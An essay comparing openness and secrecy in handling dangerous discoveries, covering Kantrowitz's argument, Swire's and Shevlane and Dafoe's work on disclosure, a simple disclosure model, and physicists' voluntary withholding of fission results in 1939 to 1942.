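# Openness and secrecy in the handling of dangerous discoveries

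## What is being compared

A *dangerous discovery* is a research result that makes serious harm easier to cause, either because someone can use it to hurt people or because the work itself can go wrong. Nuclear fission is the standard example. Others include experiments that make a virus spread more easily, new ways of breaking codes, and flaws in software that millions of people run. When researchers make such a discovery, they, their employers and their governments must decide who else gets to know. *Openness* here means that people outside a project have access to information about it. *Secrecy* means that someone deliberately denies them that access, through an agreement among researchers, a company policy or a law.

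The dispute over whether openness or secrecy serves a society better goes back at least to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. He learned of the Allied atomic bomb project in 1943 and spent the following years urging American and British leaders to open the subject to other nations. Another physicist later took the title of an essay from Bohr's saying that "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness".

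### Kantrowitz's argument

That physicist, Arthur Kantrowitz, had experience in military research. He had worked out how to keep missile warheads from burning up as they re-enter the atmosphere, and had run a laboratory that built very large lasers. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), he defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He granted that adversaries read whatever the public reads, but argued that in a long peacetime rivalry, a democracy gains more from public scrutiny and criticism than its rivals gain from the same information.

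Kantrowitz's argument starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's picture of science as trial and the elimination of error. Trials require new ideas, and Kantrowitz thought that people in a hierarchy seldom consider a new idea unless its inventor first wins support outside, which is much harder when the project is secret. He divided errors into two sorts. *Ordinary errors* can be corrected without embarrassing anyone powerful, while *cherished errors* are those in which powerful people have a stake, through their prestige, their politics or their budgets. In open science a critic attacks a cherished error at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the critic has to win a fight inside the organization, and political strength decides it even when the dispute is conducted in technical terms. Secrecy therefore does more damage to more ambitious projects. A team planning a small improvement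 can mostly follow its plan, but a team attempting a large advance will make mistakes that nobody foresaw, and its success depends on catching them.

Secrecy can also lead to corruption. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order that forbade officials to classify information, or officially mark it as secret, in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Kantrowitz read that list as a guide to what people actually use secrecy for. When an official classifies a failure to hide it and gets away with it, colleagues learn that doing so is effective and safe. As more of them copy it, enforcement gets harder, which leads still more to do the same.

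Kantrowitz explained the great secret successes of the Second World War by arguing that people take time to copy colleagues who use secrecy to get ahead. A government that sets up a new organization in an emergency fills it with people who bring their habits from open science and will not tolerate a colleague using secrecy this way. For a while, the organization has the advantages of secrecy without the corruption. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in about three years, fits this description. Kantrowitz was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

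He exempted some secrets from his argument. He thought hiding the positions of submarines was perfectly justifiable. In missile defense, he wanted engineers to keep the designs of decoy warheads secret, but wanted the science of telling a decoy from a real warhead to stay open. He also proposed a cheap check on secret work, which was to run small open research programs, staffed by people with no access to the secrets, alongside the classified ones.

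The essay lacks history. Kantrowitz pointed to the industrial revolution, which went furthest in the relatively open societies of Western Europe and America. He also cited Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, as a Soviet admission that the correlation still held. He warned readers that scientists lean toward openness because they are rewarded for publishing. At 75, he told the interviewer for Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness* that he would "like to know the history of secrecy better" so that he could make the case better.

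Some people inside the system had reached a similar view much earlier. Arvin Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* quotes the Tolman Committee, which advised in 1945 on how much of the Manhattan Project's science to release. Its members saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but they expected the same control to weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years.

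### Does secrecy get worse with age?

Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, agrees with Kantrowitz that, other things equal, a secret organization will reason worse and tolerate more corruption than an open one. But he doubts that these harms keep growing. If they do, they will eventually outweigh the benefits of any secret program, and a government should make the program public or shut it down before then. If they stay roughly level, a government can weigh a steady harm against a steady benefit and may reasonably keep its secrets for decades.

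The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, has worked in secret for decades, as have the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and most defense contractors. Lewis quickly compared such organizations in the 1980s with those in the 1950s and didn't get the impression that they had become dramatically worse. He concedes that bigger budgets could mask a decline, and that these organizations might have done even better in the open. But it was up to Kantrowitz to show the decline he asserted, and he didn't.

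A forecast from 1970 gives some idea of how difficult that would be. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, reported that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder and harder to recruit the best scientists. One member predicted that American weapons research would be "little better than mediocre" within ten years if the trend continued. Lewis looked at a period that includes those ten years and noticed no collapse, but outsiders tend to be slow to notice when a secret laboratory's work is mediocre.

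Private companies are also a difficulty for Kantrowitz's argument, because most develop products in secret and many do it well. Perhaps competitors punish a firm for clinging to its mistakes sooner than anyone punishes a government office. Or perhaps commercial secrets don't last as long, since the product has to go on sale. On either explanation, the problem is secrecy that nobody checks or that never ends, rather than secrecy itself.

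Kantrowitz's conclusion can also hold without any decay in the organization, because the *benefit* of a secret can shrink, and Lewis's reply does not refute this. Rivals spy, insiders talk, and other scientists make the same discovery independently (rediscovery). The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb, gave the same limit in Reason's *The Secrecy Charade* (1982) for keeping anything from the Soviet Union. The two estimates are not independent, since Teller sat on the task force, and neither came with data. Teller also drew a more useful distinction between a law of nature, which someone can give away in a few sentences, and manufacturing know-how, which firms have guarded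 for long periods. How fast a secret loses its value therefore depends on what the secret is.

A bigger difficulty is that Kantrowitz and the task force were asking which policy makes a country stronger. The task force noted that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946. Faster progress is a gain in electronics, but it may itself be the harm in a field whose product is a more contagious virus. A country could therefore become stronger than its rivals and still handle a dangerous discovery badly.

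### Three kinds of information

Asking "open or secret?" also ignores differences between kinds of information. Lewis suggests releasing information in whatever way most favors well-meaning people over ill-meaning ones, which will often mean publishing it and sometimes mean telling only a few people. Applying this requires knowing what the information is for.

*Enabling knowledge* helps someone do the dangerous thing, and may be a design, a method, or sometimes just the fact that the thing can work. *Safety information* concerns accidents, hazards and weak safeguards in the work itself. *Activity information* concerns who is working on what, and how far along they are.

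American nuclear policy in the 1950s shows that a government can be open with enabling knowledge while being secretive about safety information, which is nearly the reverse of what a cautious person would choose. In the middle of the decade the government declassified research on peaceful reactors, which can also make material for bombs, and according to the task force the work then sped up remarkably, at home and abroad. Yet through the 1950s and 1960s the government was needlessly secretive about radioactive fallout from bomb tests. Quist thinks this probably did much to damage the public credibility of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge.

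A closed state can also be selective about what it reveals. The physicist Frank von Hippel told the Open World Conference (2025) about Soviet initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that opened the country's nuclear weapons and missile defense programs to international scrutiny. Inspectors can learn a lot about what a state is doing without learning how to build a warhead.

The three kinds overlap. Knowledge of an unrepaired weakness in a plant is safety information to the people who work there and enabling knowledge to a saboteur. The Defense Science Board's task force faced this problem with military equipment. Its members wanted to restrict information about major weaknesses, particularly unrepaired ones, but added that the restriction must not keep people from recognizing or fixing the problem.

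Nick Bostrom divided the subject similarly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He treated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organization's goals as separate choices, each a matter of degree. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in the long run. He was much less sure about openness in source code and science, because of how it might affect races to develop AI.

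### Misuse, accident and race

A dangerous discovery can turn out badly in three ways. *Misuse* is deliberate harm by someone who has got hold of it. An *accident* is harm that nobody intended, such as a leak or an explosion. In a *race*, people build something they would otherwise have left alone, or skip precautions, because they fear a rival will get there first.

A policy that reduces one of these risks can increase another. Withholding enabling knowledge is the obvious guard against misuse, but if the same rule covers safety information, the next laboratory may repeat an accident that the first could have warned it about. Quist adds a less visible drawback of secrecy. Mistakes in a classified report are more likely to survive because the report reaches few reviewers, possibly none of them expert in the subject.

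People disagree even about whether openness eases races or worsens them. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), Bohr recalled that fear of being left behind had pushed various countries to secretly explore the military uses of atomic energy. He wanted universal access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, industrial or military. The American presidential election of 1960 is a smaller example of what can happen when activity information is missing. The challenger, John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Unacknowledged flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against the gap, but the governing party's candidate could not use it because it was secret. He lost very narrowly. Quist says only that this "possibly" affected the result, which seems right for so close a vote.

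The political scientist Kristin Lord sees risks in transparency. *The Limits of Transparency* (Aftergood, 2006) summarizes her book as arguing that some disputes rest on real conflicts of interest rather than misunderstandings, and that information about a weak state's forces can encourage a strong state to attack. Aftergood himself considered the ill effects of too much transparency "rather hypothetical", given how much governments still withheld.

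Bostrom was worried about enabling knowledge because if every developer has the same algorithms, competitors bunch together and the leader can't pause without losing the lead. Suppose that making an advanced AI system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer far ahead can do that work and stay in front, but one with rivals just behind can't. Bohr and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because hiding *what* one is doing can start a race, and publishing *how* one does it can make a race closer. They do disagree about Bohr's demand that every nation have full access to discoveries.

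### Judging the cases

A fair comparison requires knowing which kind of information people released or withheld, who received it and for how long, and assessing misuse, accidents and races separately. Partial success should also count, as when a secret held for four years and people used that time to prepare. A published warning should count for very little if no operator read it.

The evidence comparing openness with secrecy is thin. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She relays warnings from some of the writers that history cannot be rerun, that there is often only one case to reason from, and that the record may be biased. Secrecy is one of the contested themes in her review. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard's early campaign for secrecy about fission had limited or ambiguous success.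 Toby Ord stressed that Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberation and the trust needed for cooperation. These conclusions differ partly because they concern different outcomes.

Most of the missing records are on the secret side. Teller remarked in his Reason article that intelligence agencies have an interest in appearing efficient, and that officials keep the loss of a secret hidden until the proof is beyond doubt. A secret program that avoided disaster may have left no records for outsiders to read, and one that covered up an accident will have tried to leave none. Open institutions publish many of their own failures, so they look worse in a simple count. A government can also bias the record by declassifying its successes and keeping its failures secret.

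It is also impossible to observe what would have happened otherwise. The Manhattan Project combined secrecy with a war, enormous funds and many of the best physicists alive, and nobody can rerun it with open publication. The nearest substitute is a field where the rules changed while much else stayed the same, such as American reactor research before and after the mid-1950s. But even in that case, the Defense Science Board's task force did not compare the field with one that had stayed closed, and a government may well open a field just when it expects the work to advance quickly anyway.

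## When publishing a result helps attackers and when it helps defenders

The same result may help one person attack and another prepare. The *offense-defense balance of knowledge* is whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more. This balance varies so much between fields that people in different professions have settled on opposite slogans. Americans in the Second World War said that "loose lips sink ships." Programmers say that there is "no security through obscurity," meaning that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works.

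### Software secrets and military secrets

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton White House, thought that secrecy and openness could each be right in some circumstances. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) described a pit in a path, covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against the next if the first survives to tell his friends, or if they saw him fall. The defender can restore the surprise by digging several pits or moving them between attacks. A hidden camera stays useful for longer because an intruder can walk past it without learning that it is there. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they can tell each other.

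Hidden traps protect mass-market software poorly because attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and share what they learn. Suppose a designer sets traps on eleven of the twelve routes into a program, so that it freezes permanently when someone takes the wrong one. This would deter a person who has one copy and needs it to work. A hacker with many copies can keep trying until he finds the twelfth route, then post it online. He can also attack from home at almost no cost, whereas an army attacking a walled city risks lives and money on each attempt. The US military at one point reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

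Software repairs are also hard to keep secret. If Microsoft told only its authorized technicians about a flaw in its email program, at least thousands of people would have to know, and hackers would probably hear of it too. An army, by contrast, can identify its own people and order them to change a defense.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, turned this contrast into a grid that sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In what he called the open source paradigm, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. In the military paradigm, the reverse is true. Disclosure can also help both sides a great deal, as when banks warn one another about a new fraud and some criminals learn of the warning, or it can help neither because everybody already knows the information. Swire thought that advocates of open source software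 too readily assumed that attackers would learn little from disclosure, that it would lead to better defenses, and that those defenses would reach other people who needed them. Where any of these assumptions fails, secrecy may be more useful than the advocates believed.

*Security by Obscurity*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), objected that cryptographers do keep many secrets but choose them carefully. They publish the method of encryption and hide only the key, a number they can easily change if it leaks. A navy moving a troopship can't do this, because it has to hide the ship's route itself. This correction is helpful, and it weakens the case for relying on secrecy to contain a dangerous discovery. A discovery is much more like the method than the key, since nobody can replace a fact about how a virus spreads with a new one if it leaks.

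Swire's grid is also hard to apply. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, pointed out that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that attackers will need weeks to work out a weakness. He added that outsiders can't easily tell how well information flows in the underground market. Swire agreed that the amount attackers learn is often hard to estimate.

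### What attackers gain

Swire wrote about the security of systems. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked the same question about research in general. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed releasing its full GPT-2 text generator, when people on both sides of the argument were borrowing terms from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that the lessons of that field would not carry over.

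They begin with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, which they call *counterfactual possession*. Attackers might make the discovery themselves, or one group might make it and pass it to others. The question applies to less capable attackers as well as the most capable ones. A government's disinformation agency may well employ people who could do the research unaided, but many other wrongdoers couldn't, and publication would help them.

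A researcher might also argue for publishing a result because another team is about to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if everyone reasons that way, everyone publishes. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. That seems right for a journal or a funder, which can set a rule for many people at once. It is less convincing for a lone scientist whose rivals will publish next month whatever she does, because by staying silent she would lose the credit and delay the result by only a month.

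Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some never look at the scientific literature or wouldn't understand it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and skills. Research meant for defense can also help attackers, as when the design of a detector shows them how to avoid it.

Publication therefore makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". It extends to more skilled attackers when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery (the "Einstein case"), because even very able attackers then depend on the publication. It extends to less skilled attackers when the result is very easy to apply (the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for a novice who runs attack programs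 written by other people).

Different parts of a publication help different groups. In AI research, a new idea matters most to skilled groups that had almost reached it themselves. Working code matters more to less skilled groups, and model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, matter to groups that can't afford to train one. Researchers can use this to decide what to leave out, although leaving out the code often only causes a delay, because others will read the paper and write the code themselves.

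### What defenders gain

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between defenders learning a technique that helps them build a defense and learning that they have a problem. Learning about the problem is useful when a system has many hidden flaws and nobody knows which one an attacker will find, but of little use when there is a single, obvious way to misuse a technology. A defender that is a company the size of Facebook, with its own AI researchers, may have been more likely than anyone else to make the discovery independently. Publication can still help by bringing in more people to look for a solution.

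Publishing a discovery helps defenders find a fix only if one exists. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Medical researchers can't count on finding a defense, and there is still no vaccine against HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe consider a case with almost no defense, which is whether anyone should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. It would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping them protect their own. Shevlane and Dafoe allow that a country with the bomb might deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, and that some basic facts, such as the threat of radioactive fallout, would be useful for defense. By that standard, when the American government kept quiet about fallout in the 1950s, it withheld one of the few facts about nuclear weapons that ordinary people could have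 used to protect themselves.

Even when a good fix exists, applying it everywhere may be expensive. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in the locks of apartment buildings, offices and hotels that let someone with an ordinary key work out the master key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. A website's owner can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but building owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. He came from computer security, where researchers assume that publicity leads to repairs, and Shevlane and Dafoe present the quarrel as a clash between two professions, one with habits suited to software and the other with habits suited to physical locks.

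Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI is closer to the master key than to the software flaw. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and raising false alarms about real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does.

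More recent writers are also pessimistic about biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also doubts that the balance favors openness for biological risks, and recommends *structured access*, under which scientists collaborate widely but access to dangerous capabilities is restricted.

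### A model with numbers

Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors but don't say how much weight each deserves. A small illustrative model, not theirs, shows how the main factors interact. It counts the years an average target is open to attack by someone who knows the secret.

Let *L* be the number of years under consideration. A fix takes time *T* to produce, and a share *u* of targets never gets it. Attackers who don't have the secret rediscover it at a rate of *r* per year. There are three policies to compare.

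- **Publish at once.** Every target is open to attack until the fix arrives, and the unfixed share stays open for the rest of the period. The total is T + u(L − T).
- **Keep the secret and fix nothing.** The chance that nobody has rediscovered it after *t* years is e^(−rt), so the chance that somebody has is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding this up over the whole period gives L − (1 − e^(−rL))/r.
- **Tell the defenders privately, then publish after time T.** Rediscovery is the only danger during the private period, and afterwards only the unfixed share is open to attack. The total is T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r + u(L − T).

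This example uses a period of ten years (L = 10) and a fix time of three months (T = 0.25). Three months is roughly the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, had been giving software makers since 2021 (Silvanovich 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The software flaw in the table is fairly easy to rediscover, and 95% of targets get the fix. The other hazard is hard to rediscover and has no defense.

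| Policy | Software flaw (r = 0.15, u = 0.05) | Hazard with no defense (r = 0.02, u = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0.74 years | 10 years |
| Keep secret, no fix | 4.82 years | 0.94 years |
| Private notice, then publish | 0.49 years | 9.75 years |

For the software flaw, private notice is the best policy and secrecy is the worst by a wide margin. Nearly all of private notice's 0.49 years comes from the 5% of targets that never get the fix, and the risk of rediscovery during the three private months adds less than two days. For the hazard with no defense, secrecy is the best policy by an even wider margin. Publication opens every target to attack permanently, and three months of private notice only delays this by three months.

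The two cases differ in both *r* and *u*, but the fix reverses the ranking. If the software flaw were as hard to rediscover as the other hazard, secrecy would give 0.94 years, which is still worse than publishing at once. If nobody could fix the software flaw, publishing would give 10 years and secrecy 4.82, so secrecy would be better even though rediscovery is common.

The more likely rediscovery is, the more targets must go without the fix before secrecy becomes the better choice. At r = 0.15, secrecy beats private notice only if about half of the targets would never get the fix, while at r = 0.02 a tenth is enough. Secrecy can therefore be the better choice for a discovery that is very hard to repeat, even when a fairly good defense exists.

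The value of 0.15 is rough. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that more than one party had reported 12.7% of the flaws in its data. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a secret stockpile within a year. At the lower rate, secrecy would still leave software open to attack for about 2.4 years, more than three times as long as immediate publication would.

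AI is probably raising the rediscovery rate, *r*. Bagnall (2026) reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that people working on Samba, a file-sharing program, were receiving "maybe a third" of valid security bugs more than once. If attackers rediscovered a third of all flaws within three months, *r* would be about 1.6. Secrecy would then leave targets open for 9.4 of the ten years, while the time they are open under private notice would rise only from 0.49 to 0.53 years.

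### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out leaks. Spies and talkative insiders can reveal a secret before anyone rediscovers it, and the simplest way to include them is to raise *r*. Suppose that a secret lasts five years on average, which is longer than the Defense Science Board's task force thought it wise to count on. The rate is then 0.2, and secrecy about the hazard with no defense gives 5.7 years instead of 0.94. This is still better than the 10 years that publication gives. But if publishing also led researchers to a defense that protected half of the targets within three months, publication would give 5.1 years and come out slightly ahead. A dispute about such a hazard is therefore likely to depend on how long the secret would last and whether more researchers would find a defense.

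The model also overstates the case for private notice by assuming that the fix takes three months under either policy, so private notice can never do worse in the model than immediate publication. In reality, a software maker may take much longer when its customers don't know about the flaw. Swire expected companies with monopoly power and government agencies to hide more about their computer security than is good for society, which is one reason to attach a deadline to private notice.

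The model also makes the favorable assumption that every target due to get the fix gets it immediately. But people take time to install updates, and attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers using AI need no time to turn a patch into an attack. The model therefore understates the danger in the days between a patch's release and its installation.

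A flaw can leave a system open to attack without anyone exploiting it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted confirmed attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. The years in the table's two columns are also not comparable, because a year in which someone could start a pandemic is far more dangerous than a year in which someone could break into a small website.

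Accidents need separate treatment because they have no attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest replacing the attacker with a careless user, such as a laboratory with poor safety standards, and asking whether publication would lead more such users to try the dangerous work. Their other example is a student who releases a computer worm he believes is harmless, which then spreads far more aggressively than he expected. When the risk is an accident, a researcher may be able to fix the technology itself before publishing, which is rarely possible when the risk is misuse. The model also leaves out accidents that happen because a warning was withheld.

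Finally, the model covers only security. Science also brings economic growth, better lives and cooperation between countries, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these benefits can outweigh the harm even when a publication helps attackers more than defenders. They add that openness currently gives outsiders some view of AI laboratories' projects, and that nobody could hold those laboratories to account without it.

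## Withholding results by agreement: nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In 1939 and 1940 a few physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery out of the journals, without legal authority or any way to punish colleagues who published anyway. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, had found that uranium atoms split when hit by neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. At the start of 1939 nobody knew whether each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms. If it did, the resulting *chain reaction* might drive a power station or a bomb.

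### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists suspected that he wanted the patent for the money and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014).

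When news of fission reached New York, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

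On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris. He warned that fission might make bombs possible and promised to cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Weeks passed without a cable. Meanwhile, Fermi had written to Joliot about his own fission experiments and had not mentioned secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they now knew they had a competitor.

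By the middle of March both groups had detected the new neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but agreed to follow the majority and arranged for the journal to delay publication. Almost at once they learned that the French group had published the same finding in *Nature*.

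Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would stop publishing too, because otherwise Columbia could read his results while he couldn't read Columbia's, but this overlooked what Joliot would gain by publishing first.

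At the end of March Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he agreed to the plan, as did a group in Washington that had been studying fission. The organizers also recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, but the French had not agreed.

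### Joliot's refusal

Joliot and his colleagues replied that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American press release in February had already reported the Washington group's work. They had misunderstood that work, in which the physicists had seen neutrons that appear some seconds after a split and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, but Joliot answered that he would publish now.

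*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributes Joliot's refusal to one letter that the *Physical Review* had printed before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart, who used Joliot's papers and his colleagues' recollections, found more reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team expected others to break the pact and feared losing the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought private copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and that bombs were many years off. They also knew the plan only as the project of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

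George Pegram, the physicist and dean who had to settle the matter at Columbia, now decided that his group should publish too. By Szilard's account, Pegram's decision rested partly on a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, and took this as a sign that they had spread. But it was Szilard who had told the physicist, after getting him to promise secrecy.

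On April 22, *Nature* published Joliot's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so his estimate made a chain reaction look more promising than it was, while Columbia's estimate of two made it look barely possible. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, traced what followed in Germany and Britain. Within two days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about an explosive. Within a week, an official conference in Berlin had decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany, and its chairman then banned exports of uranium compounds. In London, a minister asked his colleagues to secure uranium from Belgium.

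Weart concludes that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously". That is fair as regards Germany, which by the outbreak of war was the only great power with a military office devoted to fission. But Joliot's paper also alerted Britain, and a British report of 1941 convinced American administrators that a bomb was feasible. Wellerstein regards this report as the real turning point in the American program. Joliot's paper was only one source of the report, since British work nearly lapsed during the first winter of the war and revived when two refugee physicists in Birmingham calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the rare form of uranium, U-235. Even so, publishing the paper helped start the American program, which Szilard wanted, as well as the German program he feared.

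Nobody could have kept the general idea secret by then, because newspapers had been writing about uranium explosions since February. In May a *New York Times* reporter imagined a small amount of U-235 wiping out New York City. Joliot's paper was important because it added a number from a leading laboratory, which physicists could show to a ministry.

### A year of mostly open publication

In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, who worked at a government-backed institute in Berlin, published a review of fission research that described an "exceedingly violent explosion". In England that month Rudolf Peierls hesitated over publishing a paper on how much uranium a chain reaction needs. He published it once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely. His decision shows how much such judgments depend on what the author believes the research could lead to. He and another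 physicist in Birmingham later showed how little U-235 a bomb would need, and they did not publish that result.

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. Those in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, continued. In February 1940 Szilard held back a long paper in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work. He also used the paper to put pressure on the American government. Albert Einstein passed word to the White House that it would appear unless somebody stopped it, and the government's uranium committee met again in April. At that meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists, rather than the government, impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

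Szilard had meanwhile noticed that withholding papers would hurt young physicists, who needed publications to establish a reputation. He proposed paying them extra salary for the papers they withheld, but nobody acted on this. That spring he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

Fermi and Anderson had also just measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. When Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram had decided in favor of publication a year earlier, but this time he asked Fermi not to disclose it, and Fermi complied.

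In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would make a new element that could split like uranium. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. He agreed to delay publication. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They were not defying anyone, because they hadn't seen what their work had to do with fission.

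### How the Breit committee worked

Protests about the Berkeley letter from physicists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had proposed that the National Research Council censor papers. Breit belonged to a division of the council, which advises the government on science. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart places his intervention around the beginning of June. The council set up a general committee for all fields of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. The subcommittee's other members were Jesse Beams, Lyman Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner.

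When an editor wasn't sure whether to print a paper on fission, he sent a copy to Breit, directly or through the chairman of the main committee. Breit usually mailed it to all the members, collected their opinions and told the editor the result. The members let some papers through as harmless and kept others out of print. Breit planned to circulate the withheld papers privately to a limited number of researchers. Szilard had relied on persuading authors one at a time, but now the editor made the first decision, so a paper could be stopped even if its authors didn't know it was dangerous.

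Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Authors who delayed publication could therefore still claim to have been first. The discoverers of plutonium used this arrangement. According to Inference (2021), Glenn Seaborg's group submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* after their discovery in December 1940, and the details were not published until after the war.

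In Britain the Royal Society, the national academy of science, received withheld papers for safekeeping. The physicist Patrick Blackett sent it four papers on fission in November 1940 and admitted, "I fear I forgot about them for some months", according to The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007). An author whose claim to a discovery rests on an unpublished manuscript has to trust whoever keeps it.

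The system was voluntary, and the Smyth Report called it "very successful in preventing publication". The report is an official history that praises the scientists for their cooperation, but Weart also found that Breit achieved total censorship of American fission research within a few weeks. Several members worked on uranium themselves, which made them good judges of danger but also meant that they read their competitors' unpublished papers. That privilege would have been harder to accept if the authors and judges had been commercial rivals.

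### Did silence keep Germany from building a reactor?

The best-known argument that the silence mattered concerns Fermi's measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A natural-uranium reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The main candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Physicists express absorption as a *cross section*, roughly the size of the target each atom presents to a passing neutron. Fermi and Anderson measured 3.0 millibarns for carbon, low enough to make graphite a very encouraging option.

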